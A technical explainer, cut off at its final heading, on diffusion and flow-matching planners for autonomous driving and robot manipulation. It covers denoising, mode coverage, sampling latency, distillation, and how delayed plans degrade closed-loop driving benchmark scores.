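# Diffusion planners under real-time deadlines: sampling latency and distillation into fast controllers

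## How diffusion planners work inside a control loop

A diffusion planner is a neural network that produces a path for a car, or a sequence of movements for a robot, by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps. Researchers took the method from image generation. It appeals to people who build cars and robots because one model can represent several different good ways to act in the same situation. But each denoising step normally takes one run of the network, called a network evaluation, and the vehicle keeps moving while the steps run.

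*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, which denoises all the states and actions of a trajectory at once. Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024) treat it as the pioneering study in their review of the field, *Diffusion Model for Planning*. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to robot arms that work from camera images, with a model that generates only the actions. For driving, *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffusionPlanner, which generates the car's path together with the paths of its neighbors.

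### Two ways around a van

Suppose a van has stopped in the middle of a wide one-way street, with room to pass on either side. In the recorded driving data, half the drivers pass 2.5 meters to the left of the van's center and half pass 2.5 meters to the right. Each path is a mode, a distinct valid way to act in a given situation.

Now train an ordinary network to imitate those drivers. It maps an observation to one output, and training minimizes the squared distance between that output and what the human did. If the network outputs a lateral offset $c$, its expected error is

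$$\tfrac12 (c-2.5)^2 + \tfrac12 (c+2.5)^2 = c^2 + 6.25,$$

which is smallest at $c = 0$, straight into the van. Either valid maneuver scores 12.5, twice as bad as the crash. Uneven data does not rescue the method: if 70 percent of drivers go left, the best output is one meter to the left, and the car still hits the van. The general rule is that squared error rewards the average of the demonstrated actions, whether or not anyone ever performed the average.

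This failure is called mode averaging. *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes it in policies too simple to represent the data, such as a single bell curve, which end up choosing actions that fall between two groups of demonstrations. A diffusion model can avoid this by keeping the groups apart. Chi and colleagues tested a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table, starting from a state where it can go around the block on either side. Their policy went left or right about equally often and stayed with one side for the whole attempt, while two older methods favored one side and a third failed to settle on either. Zheng and colleagues removed the route information from a driving planner and sampled repeatedly from one starting position at an intersection, which produced left turns, right turns and straight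 crossings. When they restored the route, the car turned left as instructed.

The usual argument for diffusion in control is therefore mode coverage, meaning how many of the valid modes a policy can still produce with non-negligible probability. However, *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) disputes that mode coverage explains the results on common robot benchmarks.

### From noise to a plan

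A diffusion planner uses two indices, and papers often write them with similar letters. One identifies a point in the planned motion, such as the car's position half a second from now. The other, written $t$ here, gives the noise level. A denoising step changes $t$ and revises every point in the plan together.

Training adds noise to recorded actions. Take an action $a$ from the data (it can be a whole trajectory, written as one long list of numbers), draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them:

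$$a_t = \alpha_t a + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

The designer fixes $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ in advance. At $t=0$, $\alpha_t$ is 1 and $\sigma_t$ is 0, so the action is clean; as $t$ approaches 1 the action fades out and almost pure noise remains. A common choice keeps $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy action, the observation $o$ and the noise level, and training asks it to recover the noise:

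$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon_\theta(a_t, o, t) - \epsilon \big\|^2 .$$

The network is again trained with squared error, so it again learns an average, but the car avoids the van because the later predictions average within one mode. Early in sampling, when the noise level is high, a noisy offset could have come from a driver on either side, and the best guess is near the middle. Once the noise level is low, an offset of two meters to the left almost certainly came from a driver who went left, so the network averages over only the drivers who went that way.

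The predicted noise has a second meaning. Up to a scale factor it is the score, the gradient of the log-density of actions:

$$\nabla_{a_t} \log q_t(a_t \mid o) \approx -\,\epsilon_\theta(a_t, o, t)/\sigma_t ,$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution of actions after noising to level $t$. The score points from any noisy action toward more likely ones. It also spares the designer a hard computation. A model that assigns a density to every action must know a normalizing constant, which nobody can compute exactly for long action sequences; the constant does not depend on the action, so it drops out of the gradient. Chi and colleagues credit this for the stable training of their policy.

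The sampler produces a plan by reversing the noising process. It starts with a list of random numbers. At each noise level, it uses the network to estimate the noise in the list, subtracts part of that estimate, and adds a little fresh noise. It repeats these steps at lower and lower levels until a clean action remains. The fresh noise is part of the original method, called a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), and lets an unfinished plan move from one mode toward another in the early steps.

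### Deterministic sampling and flow matching

The fresh noise turns out to be optional. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treated noising as a continuous process and proved that a deterministic process passes through the same distribution at every noise level. They call its equation the probability-flow equation:

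$$\frac{da_t}{dt} = f(t)\,a_t - \tfrac12\, g(t)^2\, \nabla_{a_t}\log q_t(a_t \mid o) .$$

The schedule $\alpha_t, \sigma_t$ determines $f$ and $g$, so only the score has to be learned. The random version replaces $\tfrac12 g(t)^2$ with $g(t)^2$ and adds a noise term. With a perfect score and small enough steps, the same share of cars passes on each side of the van in both versions. In the deterministic version, the starting noise alone determines which side a given car takes.

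A practical sampler of this kind is the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. At each step it estimates the finished action and then moves to a lower noise level $t'$:

$$\hat a = \frac{a_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta}{\alpha_t}, \qquad a_{t'} = \alpha_{t'}\,\hat a + \sqrt{\sigma_{t'}^2 - \rho^2}\;\epsilon_\theta + \rho z .$$

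Here $z$ is fresh noise and $\rho$ sets how much of it to add. One value of $\rho$ gives the DDPM, and $\rho = 0$ gives the deterministic DDIM. The level $t'$ doesn't have to be the neighboring one, so a model trained on 1,000 noise levels can sample using only 20 of them, without retraining. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 levels and used DDIM on their real robots with 10 steps according to one description and 16 according to their settings tables.

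We can work through the example of the street with the van by hand because the best possible denoiser has the formula $\hat a = 2.5 \tanh(2.5\,\alpha_t a_t/\sigma_t^2)$. We start from a random draw of 0.50, with positive numbers to the left, and take three deterministic steps.

| Evaluation | $\alpha_t$ | Noisy offset $a_t$ | Estimate of finished offset $\hat a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 m | 0.31 m |
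| 2 | 0.5 | 0.56 m | 1.84 m |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.48 m | 2.50 m |

The car passes on the left. With a draw of −0.50, every number changes sign and the car passes on the right. A planner cannot stop after one evaluation because the estimate at that point (first row) is 0.31 meters, close to the average that would cause a collision, even though this denoiser makes no errors.

Flow matching reaches a similar sampler by another route. Its clock conventionally runs the other way, from noise at 0 to data at 1. Training draws noise $z$ and a recorded action $a$, joins them with a straight line $I_t = t a + (1-t) z$, and fits a network $b_t$ to the velocity along that line:

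$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| b_t(I_t \mid o) - (a - z) \big\|^2 .$$

To act, the policy starts at a random $z$ and follows the learned velocity to time 1. The network outputs this velocity instead of the noise estimate that a diffusion model outputs, and the sampler adds no noise along the way. Each training line is straight, but the finished model's paths generally bend because lines toward different actions cross and the network learns the average velocity at each crossing. A single large step from the start would aim at the average action, as in the first row of the table. Pan and colleagues, whose flow policies work this way, use nine steps by default.

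### Slow and random are separate properties

Diffusion planners are slow because they must evaluate a network many times in sequence, with each step taking the previous step's output as its input. Song and colleagues found that DDIM's sampling time grows linearly with the number of steps. A faster chip shortens every step, and one with more parallel capacity can denoise many candidate plans at once, but the steps for each plan must still run one after another.

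A diffusion planner's randomness comes from the initial noise and from any noise the sampler adds later. With a deterministic sampler and the same starting noise every time, the planner gives the same plan for the same observation, but it needs just as much computation as before. Song and colleagues ran stochastic and deterministic samplers on a standard set of small photographs, and image quality was close for one family of models (error scores of 3.24 and 3.59, lower being better). Both samplers ran for 1,000 steps, so the deterministic one saved no computation. The flow policy in Pan and colleagues is also a fixed function of its starting noise and the observation, and it still integrates nine steps when that noise is set to zero. Conversely, a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image model, turns random noise into varied pictures in one pass.

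In DiffusionPlanner, Zheng and colleagues use DPM-Solver, a numerical solver designed for diffusion models, to reduce the number of steps. Separately, they use low-temperature sampling, which shrinks the random noise, to make the plans more consistent. They turned off low-temperature sampling to show the three maneuvers at the intersection.

Deterministic samplers tolerate skipped steps better than stochastic ones. This makes shorter schedules usable, though the time saved comes from running fewer steps, not from determinism itself. On small photographs, Song and colleagues got error scores of 4.04 for DDIM, a deterministic sampler, and 4.73 for a stochastic sampler at 1,000 steps. At ten steps, the scores were 13.36 and 41.07.

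Fixing the starting noise can also cause problems. In the van example, starting at exactly zero gives an estimate of zero at every step, so the car drives into the van even with a perfect model and a deterministic sampler. Perfect symmetry is rare on real roads, but near-symmetry is common, and a small change in the observation can then make the same starting noise produce a path around the other side.

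To eliminate the repeated evaluations, engineers use the slow pretrained diffusion model, the teacher, to train a second, faster network, the student. In distillation, the student learns to reproduce what the teacher generates in one or two evaluations. It may keep a noise input, which lets it produce different maneuvers for the same observation. Policy extraction instead trains the new policy to choose actions that score highly with a critic, a network that estimates how good an action is, while the diffusion model keeps the policy near demonstrated behavior. Chen and colleagues use policy extraction to obtain a deterministic policy, which always gives the same output for the same observation. This policy runs in a single pass. It follows one mode because of the direction of the divergence they minimize.

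### Replanning, action chunks and the layers below

Diffusion planners execute only part of each plan before replanning. Diffuser observes the current state, draws fresh noise, and denoises a complete trajectory whose first state is held fixed at the observed one. It then executes the first action, discards the rest, and begins again. This is receding-horizon control, a long-established engineering method in which a controller plans far ahead, acts briefly, and replans with new information. In its strict form, Diffuser runs the full sampler for every action.

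Fresh noise at each replanning step creates a second problem. A car that samples "left" now and "right" a tenth of a second later will waver in front of the van. Chi and colleagues address both problems by executing an action chunk, a short sequence of actions from one call of the policy. In most of their tasks, the policy reads the last two observations, predicts 16 actions and executes eight before it plans again. At ten actions a second, the policy runs once every 0.8 seconds and keeps to one side for at least that long. Longer chunks give steadier motion but make the robot slower to react to surprises. Eight actions worked best in most of the tasks they tried. They also note that a sampler can start from the previous plan instead of pure noise, which smooths the transition between chunks.

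Faster, simpler layers run below the planner. DiffusionPlanner produces about 20 plans a second, each a list of positions and headings for every tenth of a second over the next eight seconds. A tracking controller, here a linear-quadratic regulator (a standard feedback method), converts the list into steering and acceleration commands, which the car's actuators carry out. If the car replans at the full rate, it follows only the first twentieth of a second of each plan.

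In Chi and colleagues' robot experiments, the policy issues commands at 10 Hz, but the arms are controlled at higher rates. The UR5 arm accepts position commands at 125 Hz, so the software fills in intermediate positions along straight lines and caps the hand's speed. The Franka arm uses a mid-level controller that runs at about 1,000 Hz, or roughly a hundred cycles for each policy command. In every cycle, this controller solves a small optimization problem to find joint motions that follow the commanded hand position while respecting joint limits and preventing the arms from hitting each other or the table. The arm's own joint controller then tracks the result.

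These lower layers keep following the latest plan while the sampler computes the next one, so a slow planner can control a fast machine. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, the tracking controller keeps following the old path until the planner delivers a new one.

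## Where the computing time goes and why deadlines are missed

How long the car keeps following the old path depends on the planner's inference latency, the time from receiving an observation to having a usable plan. The deadline is the latest time that plan is still useful. It usually equals one period, the fixed interval at which the control system expects a new plan. In *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning*, Yun, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give 100 milliseconds (ms) as the typical budget for a planning module in Autoware, an open-source driving system that runs on real vehicles. This budget is an engineering target, not a safety limit. When they ran DiffusionPlanner on a desktop processor without a graphics card, each plan took more than 300 ms.

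### A formula for planning time

A diffusion planner begins by encoding the scene. It loads the map, the route and the recent movements of other road users, and a network condenses them into a set of features. The denoising steps come next, and each of them uses those features. Some planners then score several candidate plans and pick one. With $N$ steps, the latency is

$$T(N) = T_{\text{enc}} + N\,T_{\text{step}} + T_{\text{sel}} .$$

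Most of $T_{\text{step}}$ is spent on one network evaluation. The rest goes to the arithmetic that moves the plan to the next noise level and, in planners that steer the sampling, to computing a correction. For example, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) adjusts every step of the robot policy pi-0.5 so that each new action chunk continues the previous one smoothly. The adjustment requires a backward pass through the network at each step, and it raised the model's latency over five steps from 76 to 97 ms, an increase of about 4 ms per step.

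The formula also assumes that the planner encodes the scene only once. Once is enough, because the features do not depend on the noise level. But Yun and colleagues found that the Autoware version of DiffusionPlanner repeated the encoding at every step. Its developers had exported the entire sampling loop as one fixed graph of 18,398 operations, containing 11 copies of the denoiser: ten for the steps and one for a final evaluation that removes the last of the noise. The planning time was therefore

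$$T = 11\,T_{\text{enc}} + 11\,T_{\text{eval}} + 10\,T_{\text{solver}} ,$$

where $T_{\text{eval}}$ is one run of the denoiser and $T_{\text{solver}}$ is the arithmetic between runs. Yun and colleagues took the encoder out of the loop and stored its output, which reduces the first term to a single $T_{\text{enc}}$. The planner became 3.2 times as fast, and its paths moved by less than two millimeters.

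If the solver arithmetic is negligible, the speedup of 3.2 implies that one encoding takes about as long as three runs of the denoiser. By that estimate, the encoder took about three quarters of the computing time before the change and a little over a fifth afterward. The change would shorten a 300 ms cycle to about 94 ms without altering the weights or the number of steps.

Drawing several candidates in parallel leaves $N$ unchanged, but the extra computation still adds time on a large model. Black and colleagues timed a method that draws 16 action chunks from pi-0.5 and keeps one that fits the previous chunk. It took 115 ms, compared with 76 ms for a single chunk.

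### Fitting the formula to measurements

Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *RAPiD*, distilled DiffusionPlanner into a student that normally takes two steps. The student draws 32 candidate paths in one batch, and a critic chooses among them. The July 2026 version of the paper gives the decoder's running time at four step counts, and a straight line fits them closely:

$$T_{\text{dec}}(N) \approx 0.64 + 5.59\,N \ \text{ms}.$$

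| Steps | Decoder, measured | Decoder, fitted line | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.10 ms | 6.23 ms | 12.6 ms (estimate) |
| 2 | 11.91 ms | 11.82 ms | 18.41 ms (measured) |
| 4 | 23.10 ms | 23.00 ms | 29.6 ms (estimate) |
| 8 | 45.31 ms | 45.36 ms | 51.8 ms (estimate) |

Each step takes about 5.6 ms, whether early or late. With two steps, the whole pipeline takes 6.5 ms longer than the decoder alone. The extra time goes to loading and normalizing the inputs, encoding the scene, and any selection or output work not included in the decoder's timing. The estimates in the table assume that this overhead is the same at every step count.

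Distillation replaces the denoiser, but the student keeps the teacher's encoder unchanged, so the encoder takes as long as before. Going from two denoising steps to one would halve the decoder's time but cut the total by less than a third, and in this system it also lowers the driving score. Even if the denoiser took no time, the planner would still need 6.5 ms.

In the same comparison, PlanTF, an imitation planner that outputs a single path, completes its whole pipeline in 4.51 ms. UrbanDriver, which also doesn't use diffusion, takes 78.42 ms, so a learned planner can be slow for reasons other than repeated denoising.

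Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best breakdown of computing time from a vehicle in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model*. They installed a compressed version of their planner in a test car with an NVIDIA Orin, a computer designed for vehicles and robots. Input and preprocessing took 4.5 ms, the encoder 14.0 ms, the 15 DDIM denoising steps 66.5 ms, and selection and output 8.0 ms. Denoising took 72 percent of the 93.0 ms total.

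Pei and colleagues got this result after distilling the model, converting the denoiser to 8-bit arithmetic, and replacing a 1,000-step schedule with 15 steps. At the measured 4.4 ms a step, the original schedule would take more than four seconds. Cutting the 15 steps to two, with the same time per step, would reduce the total to about 35 ms. Three quarters of that time would be spent outside the denoiser, so engineers would gain more by speeding up the encoder than by removing another step.

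### Two timings of the same planner

Reddy and colleagues measured 100.91 ms per plan for the original DiffusionPlanner, which overruns a 100 ms budget by about one millisecond. Zheng and colleagues reported about 20 plans a second for the same planner on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, or about 50 ms per plan, which is half the budget.

Differences in what was timed probably explain little of the gap. Reddy and colleagues timed the complete pipeline, including input loading, normalization and encoding, while Zheng and colleagues' lower figure may leave some of this out. But these stages add only 6.5 ms to the student's time, and the teacher uses the same encoder. If they add about as much to the teacher's time, its sampling alone takes about 94 ms, nearly twice the full cycle that Zheng and colleagues reported.

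Most of the gap must then come from the hardware, the software or the number of steps. Reddy and colleagues report training on an RTX 4090 but do not say which card they used for timing. Repeated encoding like that found in Autoware could also produce a gap this large, though there is no evidence that it happened here.

The uncertainty affects how much speedup can be attributed to distillation. Latency fell from 100.91 to 18.41 ms, a 5.5-fold speedup. Both numbers come from the same evaluation, so their ratio is more trustworthy than either number alone. An 18.41 ms student would be only 2.7 times as fast as a 50 ms teacher, but that comparison mixes two computers, so it only roughly indicates how much the choice of baseline matters.

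### Distance traveled before a new plan

The distance a car travels while the planner computes is its speed multiplied by the planner's latency. A car covers 13.9 meters a second at 50 km/h and 30 meters a second at 108 km/h.

| Latency | At 50 km/h | At 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 100.91 ms (DiffusionPlanner, timed by Reddy and colleagues) | 1.40 m | 3.03 m |
| 93.0 ms (Pei and colleagues' test car) | 1.29 m | 2.79 m |
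| 18.41 ms (two-step student) | 0.26 m | 0.55 m |

The student saves about 1.1 meters at 50 km/h and 2.5 meters at 108 km/h. A car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 12 meters to stop from the lower speed and 56 meters from the higher one. The saving is therefore about a tenth of the braking distance at 50 km/h and less than a twentieth at 108 km/h, which is still enough to determine whether some collisions happen.

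The table assumes that the pedestrian appears at the moment the planner takes an observation. If the planner starts each plan as soon as it finishes the last, and the pedestrian appears just after an observation, almost a full cycle passes before the next observation and another passes before the new plan is ready. With a latency of 100.91 ms, the car can travel up to 2.8 meters at 50 km/h and 6.1 meters at 108 km/h in that time. Perception, communication and the brakes add further delays, which a faster sampler does not shorten.

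### Deadlines, jitter and the worst case

The same latency can meet one deadline and miss another. In Pei and colleagues' car, the low-level chassis controller runs a cycle every 20 ms or less. A planner that takes 93 ms could not run at that rate, but it only has to supply the paths that the controller follows, 10 or 11 of them a second.

Robots that execute long action chunks have even more time. Wong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, built a policy that uses a camera and a touch sensor to insert plugs and wipe boards. Its eight DDIM steps take 71.54 ms on an RTX 3090, excluding image capture, preprocessing and communication with the robot. The robot executes six or eight actions at ten per second before it replans, so sampling fits easily within the 600 to 800 ms available for each plan. However, if the plug slips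 between plans, the robot can't adjust its motion until the next chunk, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss brief contact changes.

A deadline is hard if missing it even once counts as a failure, and soft if a late result is only less useful. Latency varies from cycle to cycle, and this variation is called jitter. The worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a given computer, for any input and any state of the machine. To guarantee that a program meets a hard deadline, engineers need an upper bound on that time. Testing alone cannot provide one, because the worst case may be slower than any run in the test.

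A planner can meet its deadline on average and still miss it in some cycles. One that takes 50 ms in 99 cycles out of 100 and 500 ms in the remaining one averages 54.5 ms, well inside a 100 ms deadline. But during the slow cycle, a car at 108 km/h would travel 15 meters on an old path.

Small variations in computing time can cause missed deadlines too when the average is close to the limit. Pei and colleagues report a total of 93.0 ± 3.0 ms. If 3.0 ms is the standard deviation and the times follow a bell curve, about one plan in a hundred would take longer than 100 ms. At ten plans a second, that is about one late plan every ten seconds. Computers often produce more very slow runs than a bell curve predicts.

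### Why random plans take a predictable time

With a fixed number of steps, a diffusion planner performs the same operations on arrays of the same size in every cycle, so the random noise it draws does not make its running time vary. In the Autoware version, the array holds four numbers for each of 33 road users at each of 81 points in time. By contrast, an optimizer that iterates until it converges can take longer in a difficult scene. A diffusion planner's running time would also vary if it kept drawing candidates until one passed a safety check.

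Black and colleagues measured the delay on two robots, over 50 calls to the policy during real tasks. The model ran on a workstation with an RTX 4090, connected by cable to the robot's own computer. The table gives the average and standard deviation for each part of the delay.

| Component | Mobile robot | Stationary robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with five denoising steps | 96.89 ± 0.16 ms | 97.43 ± 0.28 ms |
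| Data link | 21.20 ± 3.12 ms | 6.89 ± 2.39 ms |
| Image resizing | 11.22 ± 5.00 ms | 1.44 ± 0.27 ms |
| Other | 9.67 ± 3.20 ms | 3.00 ± 0.68 ms |
| Total | 138.98 ± 6.71 ms | 108.76 ± 2.34 ms |

The model accounts for most of the delay but almost none of its variation (jitter). On the mobile robot, the model's running time varied by less than 0.2 milliseconds, while the time to resize images on a small onboard computer varied by 5 milliseconds. The stages outside the model also made up 30 percent of the mobile robot's delay, so timing only the model would have missed that 30 percent and nearly all of the jitter.

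Fifty calls are too few to reliably detect a delay that occurs once in a thousand. The workstation was also separate from the robot's computer, whereas a planner in a car shares a computer with other software. Yun and colleagues point out that most tests of diffusion planners take place in simulators that leave out the scheduling of programs on a shared computer and the delay from passing messages between them.

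Black and colleagues' robot software allows for jitter by recording its last ten delays and using the longest as its estimate of the next. This is more cautious than using the average, but the next delay can still exceed all ten. The timings above are not worst-case bounds either. They support the claim that a fixed-step sampler takes a consistent amount of time, but they don't show whether a complete system would always meet a hard deadline.

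### When the steps are not the bottleneck

Robot diffusion policies mostly process data other than the actions they are denoising, whereas image generators mostly process the picture being denoised. In *A Real-Time Robotic Diffusion Policy Accelerator Exploiting Self- and Cross-Guided Modal Similarity*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. Images and text make up 97.7 percent of the tokens it processes (the units into which a network divides its data), and actions make up only 2.3 percent.

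They used this imbalance to design a faster system. It reuses image features that have not changed since the last frame, discards parts of the image that have little to do with the instruction, and runs in 8-bit arithmetic on a specialized chip. None of these measures reduces the number of denoising steps. The policy took 580 ms on an RTX 3090 and 22.3 ms in a simulation of the new hardware. This 26-fold speedup comes from a comparison that favors the new system, since the graphics card ran ordinary Python code without the same optimizations. Even so, it shows that engineers can save a lot of time without changing the sampling schedule. Of the 22.3 ms, 9.6 ms went to operations that run on an ordinary processor because the chip does not handle them.

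Reusing features also makes the running time vary more. The encoder recomputes more when much of the image changes, and it recomputes everything at fixed intervals to stop errors from building up. The deadline has to allow for these full recomputations, even if the typical cycle is fast.

The clearest case is pi-0, a robot model with three billion parameters that generates actions by flow matching. Before denoising, it must process the camera images and the instruction and store intermediate results for the denoising steps. Black and colleagues report that this stage, the prefix, takes 46 ms on an RTX 4090. The robot's controller needs an action every 20 ms, so the prefix alone lasts more than two control periods. A student that needed only one denoising step, or none, would still miss the deadline. Running the model on a separate computer adds another 13 ms for communication, even over a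 good wired connection.

For such models, Black and colleagues count latency in whole control periods:

$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor ,$$

where $\delta$ is the time needed to produce a chunk and $\Delta t$ is the control period. If $d$ is zero, the policy can finish between two actions and the robot never has to wait. The mobile robot in the table above, which runs the related model pi-0.5 with the same 20 ms period, has a $d$ of six. To keep moving without a pause, it must carry out at least six actions from an earlier chunk while the model computes the next.

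## What late plans do to driving and robot performance

The scene can change while the mobile robot carries out those six actions. By the time the next chunk is ready, the observation it was computed from is about 139 ms old. This delay hardly matters if the robot is reaching for a block resting on a table, because the block is still there. It matters more for a car, which keeps moving while its planner computes and shares the road with other moving things.

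### Old observations and unstable loops

A late command is meant for a place the car has already left. Weng and Yun (2026) point out in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* that during a latency $L$, a car with speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ moves about $vL$ and turns by about $\omega L$. At 30 km/h in a bend, turning 20 degrees a second, a car with a latency of 500 ms has moved 4.2 meters and turned 10 degrees since the planner last observed it. A planner that knows its own latency can correct for much of this by predicting where the car will be when the plan starts, but it cannot predict a pedestrian's movement nearly as well.

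Delay also makes feedback less stable. Suppose a car is $y$ meters from the center of its lane, and its controller moves it back at a speed of $ky$, with $k = 2$ per second. Each decision takes $d$ seconds to compute, the old command stays in force meanwhile, and the next decision starts when the new command takes effect. The offsets at successive decisions then follow

$$y_{n+1} = y_n - k d\, y_{n-1}.$$

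The correction depends on $y_{n-1}$ because the current command was computed from the previous observation. If $d$ is 0.1 seconds, the car returns smoothly to the center. If $d$ is 0.5 seconds, a car that starts one meter to the left weaves from side to side forever, with offsets of 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on. If the delay is any longer, the swings grow over time.

In this example, the commands are late and the controller also issues them less often. If the controller issued a command every $d$ seconds and each took effect at once, the car would stay stable until $d$ reached 1 second. If it updated its command continuously but always $d$ seconds late, the limit would be 0.79 seconds. With both problems together, the limit is 0.5 seconds.

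### Driving tests with an added delay

*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes with situations such as merging, overtaking and emergency braking. The benchmark's driving score is the percentage of each route that the car completes, reduced by a penalty for every violation and averaged over the routes. The score is closed-loop, meaning the planner's decisions change what happens next.

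Wang and colleagues' planner generates a path by flow matching in a single step, so they had to add delays artificially. Each decision used the camera images from one moment, and the resulting command took effect 100, 500 or 1,000 ms later. Until then, the simulated car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering settings. They ran every route with three random seeds and the same network weights, which gave 660 runs for each delay.

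| Added delay | Driving score | Success rate | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.30 ± 0.32 | 56.36% | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.62 ± 0.58 | 52.12% | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.24 ± 1.66 | 16.67% | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 ± 0.50 | 0.91% | 6 |

The loss at 100 ms is modest but too large to be chance, since the worst seed without a delay scored 79.95 and the best seed with the 100 ms delay scored 76.13. Almost all of the loss seems to come from late commands, because the planner normally decides every 100 ms and a delay of that length leaves the decision period about the same. In the two slower rows, each decision waits for the previous one to take effect, so the car also decides only twice or once a second. Those rows therefore combine late commands with infrequent ones, as in the lane example, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

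The planner's latency on Bench2Drive is 109.9 ms. The paper compares it with other planners using its zero-delay score of 80.30. In real time, it would probably score closer to 75.62.

Holding the steering fixed for a second is worse than following an old path for that long. If the next plan were late on a bend, DiffusionPlanner's tracking controller would keep steering along the old path, while a car with fixed steering would leave the road. So the near-total failure at 1,000 ms probably overstates the harm to planners that output paths, at least when nothing unexpected happens. If a pedestrian steps out, following the old path can be as dangerous as holding the old command.

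Weng and Yun found that driving collapsed at a much shorter delay. In CARLA, they tested a small network that turns a single camera image and the car's speed directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each version of the network drove 12 runs at each delay, covering four routes at three traffic densities. With delays of up to 100 ms, every version finished at least 11 of its 12 runs. At 150 ms collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms no version finished more than one run. At delays of 100 ms or more, the control period equaled the delay, so this experiment also does not separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones. Twelve runs are enough to show a collapse this large, but they give only a rough estimate of the delay at which it starts.

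The same study shows that driving can become less precise before it becomes unsafe. One version of the network used full-size images near traffic lights and smaller images, which take less time to process, everywhere else. It crossed lane markings an average of 5.5 times per route with latencies of 50 to 100 ms and 10.8 times with latencies of 100 to 150 ms, though the spread across runs was nearly as large as the averages. It finished every run without a collision in both latency ranges. Using full-size images near traffic lights took more computing time, but this version ran far fewer red lights than one that used only small images (15 compared with 42 at the shorter latencies).

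### A milder result, and the cost of irregular delays

In *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested delay on Bench2Drive, and their main result shows a much smaller drop in score. They used UniAD, a large network that detects road users, predicts their motion and plans a path. It scored 39.53 at 20 decisions a second, 37.55 at ten and 32.85 at one. Slowing it from 20 decisions a second to one lowered its score by 17 percent, while a one-second delay lowered SWIFT's by 86 percent.

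Part of the difference may be that UniAD drives poorly even when it is fast. It never scored much above 40, and delay can't lower the score much on a route the car already fails. The two groups may also have simulated delay differently. Ji and colleagues changed the simulator so that the car repeats an action for as many frames as the computation would take. They don't make clear whether each new action is also based on an old observation. If it isn't, the car chooses actions less often but uses current information, which makes it easier to keep stable. Their formula also rounds the delay down to whole frames of 50 ms, so a computation of 130 ms holds the old action for only 100 ms.

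Ji and colleagues then replaced the fixed rates with each model's measured computing time. The score of VAD, a lighter driving network that takes about 105 ms per decision, fell by a quarter, from 42.35 to 31.92. TCP, which takes about 50 ms, scored about the same as before. They attribute VAD's sensitivity to its faster and more aggressive driving, since a faster car covers more ground during the same delay.

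UniAD averaged 2.3 decisions a second in this test and scored 30.69, less than the 33.50 it had scored at a steady two decisions a second. Scores at neighboring speeds differ by a point or two for no apparent reason, so this gap alone proves little, but Ji and colleagues found a plausible cause. UniAD runs an extra optimization when it predicts a possible collision, and each run takes more than 150 ms, so its slowest plans tend to come when there is an obstacle ahead. Removing the module that triggers the optimization raised the real-time score by 17 percent, although this also shortened the average computing time.

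In these experiments, a 100 ms delay lowered the score by anywhere from almost nothing to a quarter, so it is worth removing for some driving systems. The results for longer delays vary widely. The tested planners either used one sampling step or did not use diffusion at all. A late command should do the same harm whatever caused the delay, but the size of the harm depends on the planner, its speed and the controller beneath it.

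### Advice that can be seconds old

Some parts of a system can lag far behind the rest without much harm. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) built a sidewalk robot whose planner generates new candidate paths 5 to 20 times a second. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, picks the best candidate. It handles situations such as junctions better than the planner's own scoring, but takes one to three seconds to respond.

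By the time the chosen path arrives, the robot has moved and the planner has new candidates. Peng and colleagues shift the chosen path into the robot's current frame of reference and compare it with each new candidate. Candidates that resemble it get a higher score, which steers the robot toward a new path consistent with the earlier choice. This influence fades with a time constant of about three to five seconds.

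Advice such as "stay on the sidewalk" remains useful for longer than the exact path that expressed it. In simulation with a deliberately weakened planner, the robot succeeded more than 80 percent of the time even when the advice was five seconds old. When the robot instead followed the chosen path until the next answer arrived, its success rate collapsed at delays above two seconds.

SWIFT relies on the same distinction. A large video model summarizes the scene once a second, and each summary is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old when the planner uses it. A small, fast encoder adds features from the current camera images at every decision. The car scored 80.30 with these old summaries, but 11.32 when its commands were one second late.

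Robot arms can also stop and wait for the next plan when the objects around them are still. They lose time but do not act on old information. An arm that keeps moving, or handles something that can slip, has the same problem as a car. Black and colleagues also injected delays into robot tasks to evaluate a method that computes the next action chunk while the robot executes the current one.

### Benchmarks that stop the clock

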